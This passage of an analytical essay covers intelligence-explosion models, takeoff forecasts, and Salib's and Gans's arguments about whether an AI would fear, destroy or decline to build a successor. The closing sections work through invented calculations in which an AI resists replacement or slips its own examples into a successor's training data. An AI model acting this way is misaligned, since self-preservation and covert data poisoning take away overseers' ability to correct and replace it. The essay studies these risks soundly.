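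Tadepalli objects to a more basic assumption, that enough weak researchers can always do the work of a strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work a given amount of computing power can do. Progress accelerates only if both improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread across more and more tasks.

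Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. He estimates a return of 3.45 on capability and 1.07 on efficiency, both above the required 1. The 95% ranges are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

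He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing inputs from the range of published evidence, and progress accelerated in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance, because the inputs are rough and come from past AI development. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The high figure for capability is somewhat doubtful, because it relies on 96 tasks to represent all of AI research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do all the engineering in a research project and still abandon its best ideas.

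Tadepalli's near-even split is consistent with the finding that the loop was too weak in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI was adding at the time, while Tadepalli calculated where the process would lead if AI kept taking over research tasks at its recent pace.

### Computing power for experiments

All of these estimates could be too optimistic if research is limited by a shortage of something other than researchers. The most disputed possible limit is the computing power needed to test ideas, which Tadepalli leaves out of his model and Chan and colleagues leave out of their series of doublings.

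The dispute is about whether thinking can replace experiments. A larger or cleverer workforce might choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each, which would make labour a substitute for computing power. But if good ideas are worthless until they are tested in expensive experiments, the two are complements, and a million extra researchers would mostly wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well computing power can substitute for researchers, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per researcher. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution.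 If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and if it is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra computing power.

Whitfill and Wu got 2.58, which means the two are easy to substitute. When they repeated the analysis using a different input, the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The price of a unit of computing fell, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The same history therefore supports either answer, depending on whether research needs full-size experiments.

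Neither result is solid, because both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report's figure for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and final training runs only 10%. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently as a check, the first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

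Whitfill and Wu show that if the two are complements, progress could accelerate on fixed computing power only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case, human researchers alone would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have always reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so AI could speed these up as it improved the algorithms. This helps if small experiments are informative, but not if experiments have to be run at the scale of the largest models. Better algorithms let a company get proportionally more out of its largest training runs too, so the number of full-size experiments it can run stays the same. A company that could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many, but a single improvement of that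 kind would increase the number only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Researchers can already do this to some extent, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve it.

In practice, the amount of computing power is not fixed, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model but have not yet estimated its strength. The loop is slower than a change in software, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

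### Data and human judgement

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics, programming and much of AI research, developers can get around this by training a model on its own successful attempts. That is harder in biology, where experiments have to wait for living cells to grow or respond.

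Progress could accelerate in some abilities and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to optimise algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so a system could in principle become superhuman at improving training code while making little progress at running a business or negotiating with a rival.

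Even within AI research, the easy gains may run out. If an AI nearly eliminates half the cost of a training process but cannot reduce the other half, the total cost only halves. Some improvements also have low ceilings. Chip software that already reaches 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then slows until AI learns to help with whatever is holding it back.

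METR saw something like this on a small scale when it gave agents a public challenge in which people compete to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. Human contributors need an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed, and the agents found their first improvements for much less. After a few thousand dollars of spending per run, the agents almost stopped finding more, while people continued to make progress. The scarce input here is human judgement, which more agents of the same quality would not supply, though better agents might. This result comes from only one task.

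### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which is a stronger claim than that AI progress will speed up. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which Chalmers and Bostrom, its leading philosophical defenders, have not provided. Bostrom argues that the rate of improvement depends on how much skilled effort goes into a system and how hard the system is to improve, and that the effort could grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad accepts that this would produce an intelligence explosion but finds little reason to believe it would happen.

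Two of Thorstad's reasons are that good ideas become harder to find and that progress in a complicated process is limited by its slowest part. Both are correct, and the economists build both into their models. Neither rules out an acceleration, because the number and quality of automated researchers would be growing at the same time. The outcome depends on whether they grow faster than the obstacles do. The chess estimate of 0.83 supports Thorstad, while the language model estimate of 1.9 supports Chalmers. Thorstad's conclusion that the growth assumptions lack support still fits the data of 2026, which don't reliably show whether the return to research is above or below 1. The same data don't justify confidence that an explosion will not happen.

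Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring only linear gains in what computers can do, such as how well they play chess. The Epoch index shows the same pattern, since each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points. But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale, and nobody knows whether ten points on the index is a small or a large increase in intelligence. The growth condition doesn't depend on the scale. If Epoch AI doubled the number of points between models, the response of capability to better algorithms would double, the response of research effort to each point would halve, and the product would be unchanged. Steady gains on a benchmark are therefore enough for an acceleration if each of them makes research sufficiently faster.

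His remaining objection is that physical limits will stop the process, just as they must eventually stop transistors from shrinking. Chan and colleagues agree that the return to research must at some point fall below 1, but such a limit would end an acceleration without preventing one from starting. In Burtsev's model, improvements compound for a time, then research becomes harder as systems approach the limit of the current approach, and the reproduction number drops below 1 again unless a new approach moves the limit. How far systems get before then depends on how much room for improvement today's software has left, which nobody has been able to measure.

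## How short each generation can become

However strong the feedback loop is, each improvement has to be built into a working system before it can lead to the next. If an AI finds a better training method, someone has to train a model with it before that model can start work on its own successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term biologists use for the average age of parents when their children are born. He argues that it largely determines how explosive AI progress can become, and that researchers have neglected it.

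### Why the steps have to shrink

Jones's equation describes continuous progress, in which every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Growth with a total elasticity of 1.5 would therefore rise past every finite level within about 41 months.

With a fixed generation time there is no asymptote, however fast the gains grow. Suppose a new system arrives once a year. The first is twice as capable as the system before it, the second 4 times, the third 16 times and the fourth 256 times. The time capability takes to double falls from a year to six months, then three months, then six weeks. After four years capability is 32,768 times its starting level, and a year later it is more than two billion times. It is still finite at every date, because developers have built only a finite number of systems by then, each a finite improvement on the last.

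Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Let T₁ be the time that the first turn of the loop takes and ΔA₁ the capability that it adds, with T₂ and ΔA₂ for the second turn, and so on. Capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if both of these statements are true:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Under the first condition, infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. Under the second, the total gain eventually exceeds any fixed limit. This can happen even if the gains shrink from one turn to the next, as long as they don't shrink too quickly.

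Generation times can fall towards zero and still fail the Zeno condition. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first thousand take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4, and the total eventually passes any number of years. No gain per generation, however large, can then produce an asymptote. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, the total is finite and tiny gains are enough to produce one.

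However, that total is about 100 years, and for most of that century a loop with tiny gains and an asymptote would be far behind a loop with huge gains and no asymptote. Whether a curve has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is on a human timescale. Ord makes a similar point when he warns that a steady tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of progress every year, even though it wouldn't change the shape of the curve.

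In the usual economic models, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result comes from the type of equation economists choose. Even continuous models allow a narrow band of growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, and this becomes the default case once the model includes separate steps. Growth is faster than exponential whenever each step multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last, but an asymptote also requires steps that take almost no time.

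A large company might make thousands of small improvements at once, making progress nearly continuous. Ord considers a version of this in which capability grows smoothly, but its growth today depends on how capable the systems were some time ago. If that delay is fixed, there is still no asymptote.

His analysis also shows that there are limits to what anyone can learn from current data. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year but finite at every later date, though an economist who saw only the first three months might conclude that it was on course for infinity. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but a measurement over a limited period can't confirm or rule one out, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves later.

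An asymptote may also be less dramatic than it sounds. METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite, but that would only mean a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test. The system might still learn slowly or lack originality.

### Solomonoff's example

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion driven entirely by shorter generations. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, a trend known as Moore's law. Suppose each doubling had been taking two years when AI researchers, running on the computers they improve, took over the work. Each time speed doubles, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, adding up to 4 years, at which point speed would be infinite.

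Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than 3 months. The first four doublings happen on the same dates as before, so speed reaches 16 times its starting level at 3 years and 9 months. The fifth takes 3 months instead of six weeks, bringing speed to 32 times its starting level at year 4. After that, speed doubles four times a year, growing 16-fold annually. The table shows how much the results depend on this minimum.

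| Shortest possible doubling | Speed at year 4 | Speed at year 6 | Growth per year after year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | infinite | – | – |
| 3 months | 32 times | 8,192 times | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 16 times | 256 times | 4-fold |
| 1 year | 8 times | 32 times | 2-fold |
| 2 years (no feedback) | 4 times | 8 times | 1.4-fold |

Ord thinks a real explosion could follow a similar course. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the work, generations shorten and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. It levels off when the systems approach a limit set by their hardware, algorithms or training data. The example's assumptions favor an explosion, because they ignore that each doubling takes more resources than the last.

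### What sets the floor

According to Ord, the loops that improve AI vary greatly in length. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, while replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the circuits of the most advanced chips, might take decades. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each changes only a small part of the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine took only about four hours per loop, but its underlying model never changed.

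The main obstacle for software is probably the training run, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly training an existing model further. They can also make training more efficient. If this halves the computing power they need, they can train an equally good model in about half the time or a better model in the same time. Only the first option shortens the generation, so a company that always trains the best model it can may never get close to the minimum length. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these methods could help.

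Experiments add to the delay because some must finish before researchers know what to try next, and extra researchers can't shorten that sequence. Chip production is slower still, but it doesn't hold up improvements in software. People could also deliberately set a minimum length for each generation. Ord mentions mandatory pauses when systems reach certain levels of capability, and limits on how much capability may increase in a month.

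Burtsev reached a similar conclusion with different equations. In his model, extra chips and staff can speed up an explosion only to a certain point. If each gain leads to one twice as large in the next development cycle, and a cycle takes six months, gains can at most double every six months. To go faster, developers must shorten the cycle or gain more from each one.

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how long their cycles are. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training a month or two apart. These intervals are not generation times, because the first model may have contributed little to a successor already in training. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

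### Fast and slow takeoff

Researchers were arguing about the speed of takeoff long before there was anything to measure. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, debated it with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that once one project's AI became good enough at improving itself, the project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world over weeks or hours instead of years or decades. Hanson replied that intelligence depends on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge from many sources. A project that could borrow and trade them would do better than one that tried to invent everything itself, so no project would get far ahead. He still thought AI could lead the whole economy to double within months or even weeks, so the two disagreed mainly about whether one system would get far ahead of the others.

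In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be a drastic change, since output now takes more than twenty years to double. His main argument for expecting a slow takeoff was that people will build slightly worse versions of a powerful AI before they build the powerful one, and that those versions will already have transformed the economy.

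Yudkowsky's side often points to human evolution. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains in most respects, yet only humans build cities and rockets, so a modest change in design can lead to an enormous change in ability. Christiano answered that evolution left easy gains unused because it was not selecting for the ability to build technology. AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss such gains.

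So far, Christiano and Hanson have mostly been right about how the process would begin. Companies have released many models, each somewhat better than the last, and sold them widely, while several competitors have stayed close together. But if AI research became ten times as fast within a year and a half of full automation, as Chan and colleagues calculate it might, there could easily be too little time for the economy to go through a four-year doubling. Takeoff would then count as fast on Christiano's definition, even if each model had been only a little better than the one before.

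A September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues shows how widely researchers now take the possibility seriously. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, a definition that doesn't involve infinity. They consider this possible but uncertain. They note that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

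Forecasts have changed quickly. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose over all its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

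The largest change came after METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

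These dates come from several methods, whose results range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The simplest assumes that progress won't accelerate further and still gives 2027. But most of the methods rely on the same few measurements from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's report at under 4%. Such a large miss is a reason to take the acceleration seriously, but it also casts doubt on the model.

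Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finding that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and warns against expecting full superintelligence that year. The same post reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause.

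An early takeoff need not be fast, since it could begin in 2027 and last ten years. The evidence that AI development has begun to accelerate is stronger than the evidence about how far the acceleration will go. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarising METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that by default the pace could increase further.

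### How far ahead a successor or a rival can get

The gap in capability between an incumbent and its successor is roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the generation time. If a generation takes six months, the successor is six months of progress ahead at today's pace. If progress became ten times as fast and a generation still took six months, the successor would be ahead by what now takes five years. The incumbent, or the people in charge of it, would have to judge a system much less like anything they had seen before. Ord worries about this case because such large jumps would leave society no chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems.

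If generations shorten as much as progress speeds up, each system is still six months of today's progress ahead of the last, but it arrives after only 18 days. Each successor would be familiar, but there would be little time to examine it. After ten such generations, about six months in total, the latest system would be as far ahead of the first as it would be after one large jump. An incumbent that cares about what happens after its immediate successor therefore gains little from small steps.

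The gap in capability between rivals depends on how fast progress is and how far one trails the other in time. In Solomonoff's example, a three-month lead at the start makes the leader's computers about 9% faster than its rival's. Once doublings take three months, the same lead makes them twice as fast. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a rival three months behind would trail by 30 months of progress at today's pace, even if it followed exactly the same path and never fell further behind in time. Ord expects wider gaps to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, as Yudkowsky did.

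A rival's delay can change. A leader could lengthen it by having more chips or by keeping its best models for its own research. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were all unreleased, so competitors couldn't use them or learn from their answers. But the delay can also shrink as ideas spread or rivals steal them. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download were four months behind the best closed ones. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Stealing the model would close the gap at once, however fast progress was.

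The gap should also narrow when the leader approaches a limit and progress slows, unless the rival's approach has a lower limit. A temporary lead could still be decisive. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that this prospect could tempt its rivals to act first. How long a lead must last depends on what the leader needs to do. An attack on computer networks might take days, while an advantage that depends on new factories could take years to build, by which time the rival might have caught up.

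## Why a successor could threaten the AI that builds it

A successor far ahead of the incumbent endangers it only if their goals conflict. Salib argued in a May 2023 draft, published a year later by the legal and security publication Lawfare, that an incumbent building its own successor could not count on avoiding conflict by passing on its goals. He considers systems with separate goals, systems with copies of the same goal and systems trained on one shared objective, and finds a reason for conflict in each case.

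### A separate goal

Salib imagines an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, a standard example in the field. To get more material, it builds a more powerful AI and gives it the goal of collecting the world's steel. The new system takes steel wherever it can, including from the hardware the paperclip AI runs on. The paperclip AI then tries to disable the steel AI. Because the steel AI can't collect steel if it is turned off, it resists and destroys the paperclip AI.

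People worry that they will make the same mistake and give a powerful system a goal that leaves out something they care about. Salib calls two agents independent if either can achieve its final goal without the other achieving its own. He says that such agents are "trivially" competitors for resources and have an incentive to disempower or destroy each other. But different goals lead to conflict only when both systems need the same scarce things, and fighting makes sense only if the winner gets more than it would by sharing or trading. The steel AI meets both conditions, because its goal has no upper limit and its maker is too weak to bargain with it.

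### A copy of the same goal

The obvious remedy is for the incumbent to give the successor the same goal it has itself. This seems easier for an AI than for humans, because nobody can write down everything that people care about, but an AI's developers wrote its objective function, the rule that scores it during training, as code. The incumbent could copy that code into the successor.

Whether copying the function into the successor helps depends on what the function counts. Suppose it counts only the paperclips made by the system that runs it. The successor's copy then counts only the successor's paperclips, so the two systems compete for the same metal, and the successor is better at getting it. The code is identical, but "paperclips that I make" refers to different paperclips in each system. If the function instead counted every paperclip in the universe, the two systems would have no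 reason to compete.

Salib expects training to give most AIs goals that refer to themselves. An AI rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn almost nothing about how to make one, so developers reward an AI for what it does itself.

That explains why the reward depends on the AI's own output, but it doesn't determine what the AI learns to value. If the AI is the only paperclip maker in its training environment, it earns the same reward whether its goal is "paperclips get made" or "I make paperclips", so training could produce either. An AI with the first goal would welcome a better paperclip maker, while an AI with the second would see it as a rival. Its developers couldn't tell from its training scores which goal it had learned.

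### One objective, different goals

The incumbent could tie the successor to itself more closely by having both systems work for a single score, which one function computes and stores in one place. Neither could then score well while the other scored badly. The incumbent could build the successor as a second system or retrain itself to become the successor. Humans can't share such a score with an AI or retrain themselves into one.

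Salib replies that the incumbent may not care about its objective function. Through goal misgeneralisation, it may have come to value something that merely correlated with high scores. He compares this with natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more descendants but produced people who want food and sex for their own sake. Learning about evolution did not change those wants. He asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving in return for a guarantee that their descendants would be 20% more fertile.

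In his main example, the incumbent learned to make paperclips by bending metal. Each paperclip raised its score, and it came to value bending metal into that shape. It now trains a successor on the same function. The successor must be free to find better methods, since that is why it is being built. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is much more efficient, scores highly and comes to value casting.

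The successor is an improvement by the score that the two systems share, but a disaster by the incumbent's own standards, because it will use metal for casting that could have gone into bending. The incumbent therefore has reason to stop the successor, and the successor has reason to destroy the incumbent first because it can predict this. Salib concludes that the incumbent would do better not to create the successor.

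He expects goals to go astray like this by default in highly capable systems. For any objective, many other goals earn almost the same reward in training. A system will probably earn its first rewards by pursuing one of these, and later training builds on that start. Concrete goals also make planning easier. People can decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food, but not by estimating how many distant descendants each option would bring. Finally, a system that aimed directly at its score might tamper with the scoring, and developers discard systems they catch doing this.

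If early rewards have such lasting effects, two training runs on the same objective could produce different goals even if nobody made a mistake. An incumbent that only duplicated itself or moved to faster hardware would keep all its parameters, and its learned goals with them. But if it trained a new system, it couldn't solve the problem by copying those goals instead of its objective function. To pass on a love of bending, it would first have to find that goal among billions of parameters.

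The example is neater than a real case would be. Salib acknowledges that the goals an AI learned would probably look less coherent to humans. If an AI had many loosely related preferences, its successor might share only some of them, but that would be less of a threat than a successor that shared none.

### When the system changes itself

One could object that an AI which improves itself by retraining is still the same AI, so there is no second system for it to fear. Similarly, a person who studies chemistry becomes more knowledgeable without creating a rival.

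Salib answers that his argument depends on whether the AI's goals survive, not on whether it remains the same system, so he can set aside puzzles such as the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the originals is left. An AI that values bending loses as much by becoming an AI that values casting as by building one.

*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same point about people, using the example of a brain implant that you know would raise your IQ but also make you want to kill your loved ones. Almost everyone would refuse it, and knowing that they would still be the same person afterwards wouldn't reassure them.

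A system may also fail to keep its goals when it makes the changes itself. Earlier theoretical work by Everitt supported Omohundro's view that an agent will preserve its goals, but assumed that the agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops this assumption and concludes that an agent that optimises imperfectly can lose its alignment exponentially as it modifies itself. Mistakes can compound because each altered version chooses the next change.

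Salib's reply works for a goal like "bend metal", which doesn't mention the system, but less well for one like "maximise the metal that I bend", which he thinks is more likely. An AI with the second goal has to know whether its modified self will count as "I". If it will, everything the improved system bends counts towards the goal, and the AI should welcome the change. Otherwise, the improved system is a rival, even if the goal is perfectly preserved. Identity therefore matters for this kind of goal, and developers are unlikely to have specified what counts as "I".

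### Gans's model

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Gans had already used an economic model to argue that an AI might refuse to build a more powerful one. Most economic models describe voluntary trade, so they are of little use for studying a superintelligence that can take what it wants. Gans instead adapted Piccione and Rubinstein's (2007) "jungle economy", in which the strong take from the weak.

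The model has one AI and a large population of people. Each person owns some resources and has a strength between 0 (weakest) and 1 (strongest). The AI wants only to make paperclips and starts with no resources or strength. Any player can take everything from a weaker one without any loss, and the weak can't form alliances. The AI therefore ends up with everything if it becomes stronger than every person and can always use more resources.

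Becoming stronger does cost something. If the AI raises its strength to y at a cost of c(y), it can take what everyone weaker than y owns:

resources left for paperclips = everything owned by people weaker than y − c(y)

The AI gains from becoming stronger as long as the next person up in strength owns more resources than the AI needs to use to overpower them. For example, if that person has 10 tonnes of steel and the AI uses 4 to become strong enough to take it, the AI gains 6 tonnes. If this holds for each person up to the strongest, the AI takes everything, an outcome known as the paperclip apocalypse. The AI can use only what it has already taken for each step, so the first step must require no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine the AI starting with persuasion or trade.

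So far the AI has simply bought its strength. Gans then makes two assumptions about how AIs improve:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals.
- Gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power.

He defends the first with the economic idea of the division of labour, since a specialist usually learns a task better and faster than a generalist. The paperclip AI must therefore decide whether to switch on an AI that will become more powerful than itself.

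According to Gans, anyone who switches on an AI has a control problem if that AI has different interests, is stronger than its maker, and wants more than the combined resources of its maker and everyone weaker. This applies whether the maker is a person or another AI. A power-seeking AI meets all three conditions. It would spend everything it obtained on gaining more power, leaving the paperclip AI with nothing. A rule requiring it to hand over spare resources wouldn't help, because it would never have any. Since switching it on would take the paperclip AI from making some paperclips to making none, the paperclip AI leaves it off.

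The paperclip AI will still switch on research AIs that find better ways to turn resources into paperclips, because in Gans's model a research AI has no strength and can't take anything. The paperclip AI keeps getting better at its job but gets its materials only through voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that it can't make people worse off. Salib's conclusion is broader, because in his example the incumbent had reason not to build even the casting AI, which was only a better paperclip maker.

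### Whether the assumptions hold

Salib praises the paper but thinks it relies on two strong assumptions. One is that an AI can improve only by creating narrower AIs that specialise in gaining power, which roughly combines the two assumptions Gans lists. The other is that the AI can't solve the alignment problem.

The assumption about specialists doesn't fit how developers improve AI in 2026. General-purpose models help build other general-purpose models, and developers also train existing models further. Research ability is also hard to separate from power. A system that can rewrite complex software is probably also good at breaking into it, so an AI that used only research systems could still end up with dangerous ones.

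Gans also considers an alternative, an "integrated" AI that changes as it learns but can commit itself to its original goals. Such an AI could gain power without handing it to another agent, which would make the paperclip apocalypse possible again. Gans writes that he can't determine in his paper whether an AI could make this commitment. His result therefore depends on whether a self-improving system becomes a different agent, a question that Salib can mostly avoid.

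Gans gives a reason to think that alignment would be hard for an AI too. Suppose the paperclip AI told its power-seeking AI to gain a certain amount of power, hand over the resources and stop. The power-seeking AI would then have no further purpose, so stopping would mean switching itself off for good. It would stay on if it saw some chance of being needed again, and keep gathering power if it saw some chance of needing more. This is a difficulty for a system that pursues its goal without limit, but not for one that values doing what its maker asks. Gans accepts that an AI whose interests mirror its maker's might let the maker keep the off switch.

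The model also has a problem that neither of them mentions. The paperclip AI refuses to switch on the power-seeking AI because it would lose the paperclips it could otherwise make. But it has no strength, and under the rules of the jungle, anyone stronger can take what it owns. It can make paperclips only if people respect its property, and the model gives them no reason to do so. If people would take everything anyway, the paperclip AI loses nothing by switching the other AI on.

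Gans acknowledged these limits. In the Digitopoly blog post announcing the paper, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), he called the argument preliminary. *AI and the paperclip problem* (Gans, 2018), a summary for general readers, says his optimistic result would fail if AIs could improve without rewriting themselves, or could solve the control problem "with perfect confidence". Gans kept the same model and both formal assumptions in a 2018 working paper, and *AI & Society* published the article in 2026, almost nine years after he first drafted it. Peer review can check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but real AI systems might still not satisfy them.

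### When a dangerous successor is still worth building

An AI wouldn't need perfect confidence to build a successor. People take risks when the possible gain is large enough, and an AI that weighed up outcomes would do the same. A successor could therefore be worth building even if it is dangerous.

**An invented example.** Suppose an incumbent rates each possible future by how well it serves the incumbent's goals. The present future, without a successor, is worth 1. A future with an aligned successor is worth 3, and one with a misaligned successor is worth 0. If p is the chance that the successor turns out aligned, building it is worth 3p on average. Building pays if

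3p > 1, or p > 1/3

At a 40% chance of alignment, the incumbent would build the successor even though it would probably lose everything it cares about.

Now suppose it expects a 70% chance that someone will replace it anyway, with a system that doesn't share its goals. If it does nothing, it has only a 30% chance of keeping the present future, so doing nothing is worth 0.3. Building now pays if

3p > 0.3, or p > 1/10

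This assumes that the incumbent's own successor would prevent the other replacement. The table gives, for some other values, the lowest chance of alignment at which the incumbent gains by building a successor.

| Value of an aligned successor | No other replacement | 70% chance of replacement | 90% chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 20% | 7% |
| 3 | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

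A commenter on the online forum LessWrong raised a similar objection in a discussion of Gans's summary, *AI and the paperclip problem*. An AI in a factory can make a limited number of paperclips, while a superintelligent successor with the same goal could make an astronomical number. If the AI values every paperclip equally, it should accept almost any chance of success. The objection depends heavily on the AI's goal. If the AI cared much less about each additional paperclip, its case would be closer to the first row of the table than the last.

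The same commenter pointed out a difference between humans and AIs that weakens Salib's comparison. Most people have roughly similar values, so a researcher who isn't sure of having solved alignment can ask others for help or wait for someone else to solve it. A paperclip AI knows that nobody else shares its goal, so nobody else will build a superintelligence that makes paperclips if it doesn't.

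Salib's conclusion could still be right. If alignment is as hard as he thinks, the chance of success might be one in a thousand or less. That is too low for every case in the table except the last, where one in a thousand only breaks even. But to support his conclusion this way, he would need to estimate both that chance and how much the incumbent stands to gain, and he does neither.

Current models have good reason to expect replacement. Salib notes that people will probably stop paying to run old models once they have better ones, and developers release new models often. An AI company's current model doesn't decide whether it will have a successor, but it might be able to influence what the successor values, for example by slipping its own examples into the training data. The worse its prospects are, the more reason it has to take that risk.

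An AI that expects to be replaced can also have more reason to resist openly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if an AI with a goal of self-preservation knows that a new version will replace it, it may act against humans even if it isn't certain its plan will work. As an invented example, suppose an AI's plan to prevent its replacement has a 40% chance of working, and its developers will delete it if the plan fails. An AI that felt sure of being kept would leave the plan alone, but one facing a 70% chance of replacement would try it, because the plan would raise its chance of survival from 30% to 40%.

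The result changes if the incumbent trusts its developers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system replacing it would share its goals. Doing nothing is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 3, or 0.72. The incumbent would build its own successor only if that successor had at least a 24% chance of sharing its goals, and the plan to prevent its replacement would no longer be worthwhile.

### Modest goals

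These calculations assume an incumbent that cares about the long-term future and can always gain from greater ability, but many systems may not be like that. For example, an AI that wants only to finish a report by Friday has no reason to fear a successor that arrives on Monday, and no reason to build a successor unless it would help with the report.

A goal with an upper limit has a similar effect. An AI that wants exactly a million paperclips, and is sure of getting them, has nothing to gain from building a successor. In the invented example, an aligned successor would be worth 1, the same as the present. If other people built a successor, the AI would object only if that successor threatened its million paperclips.

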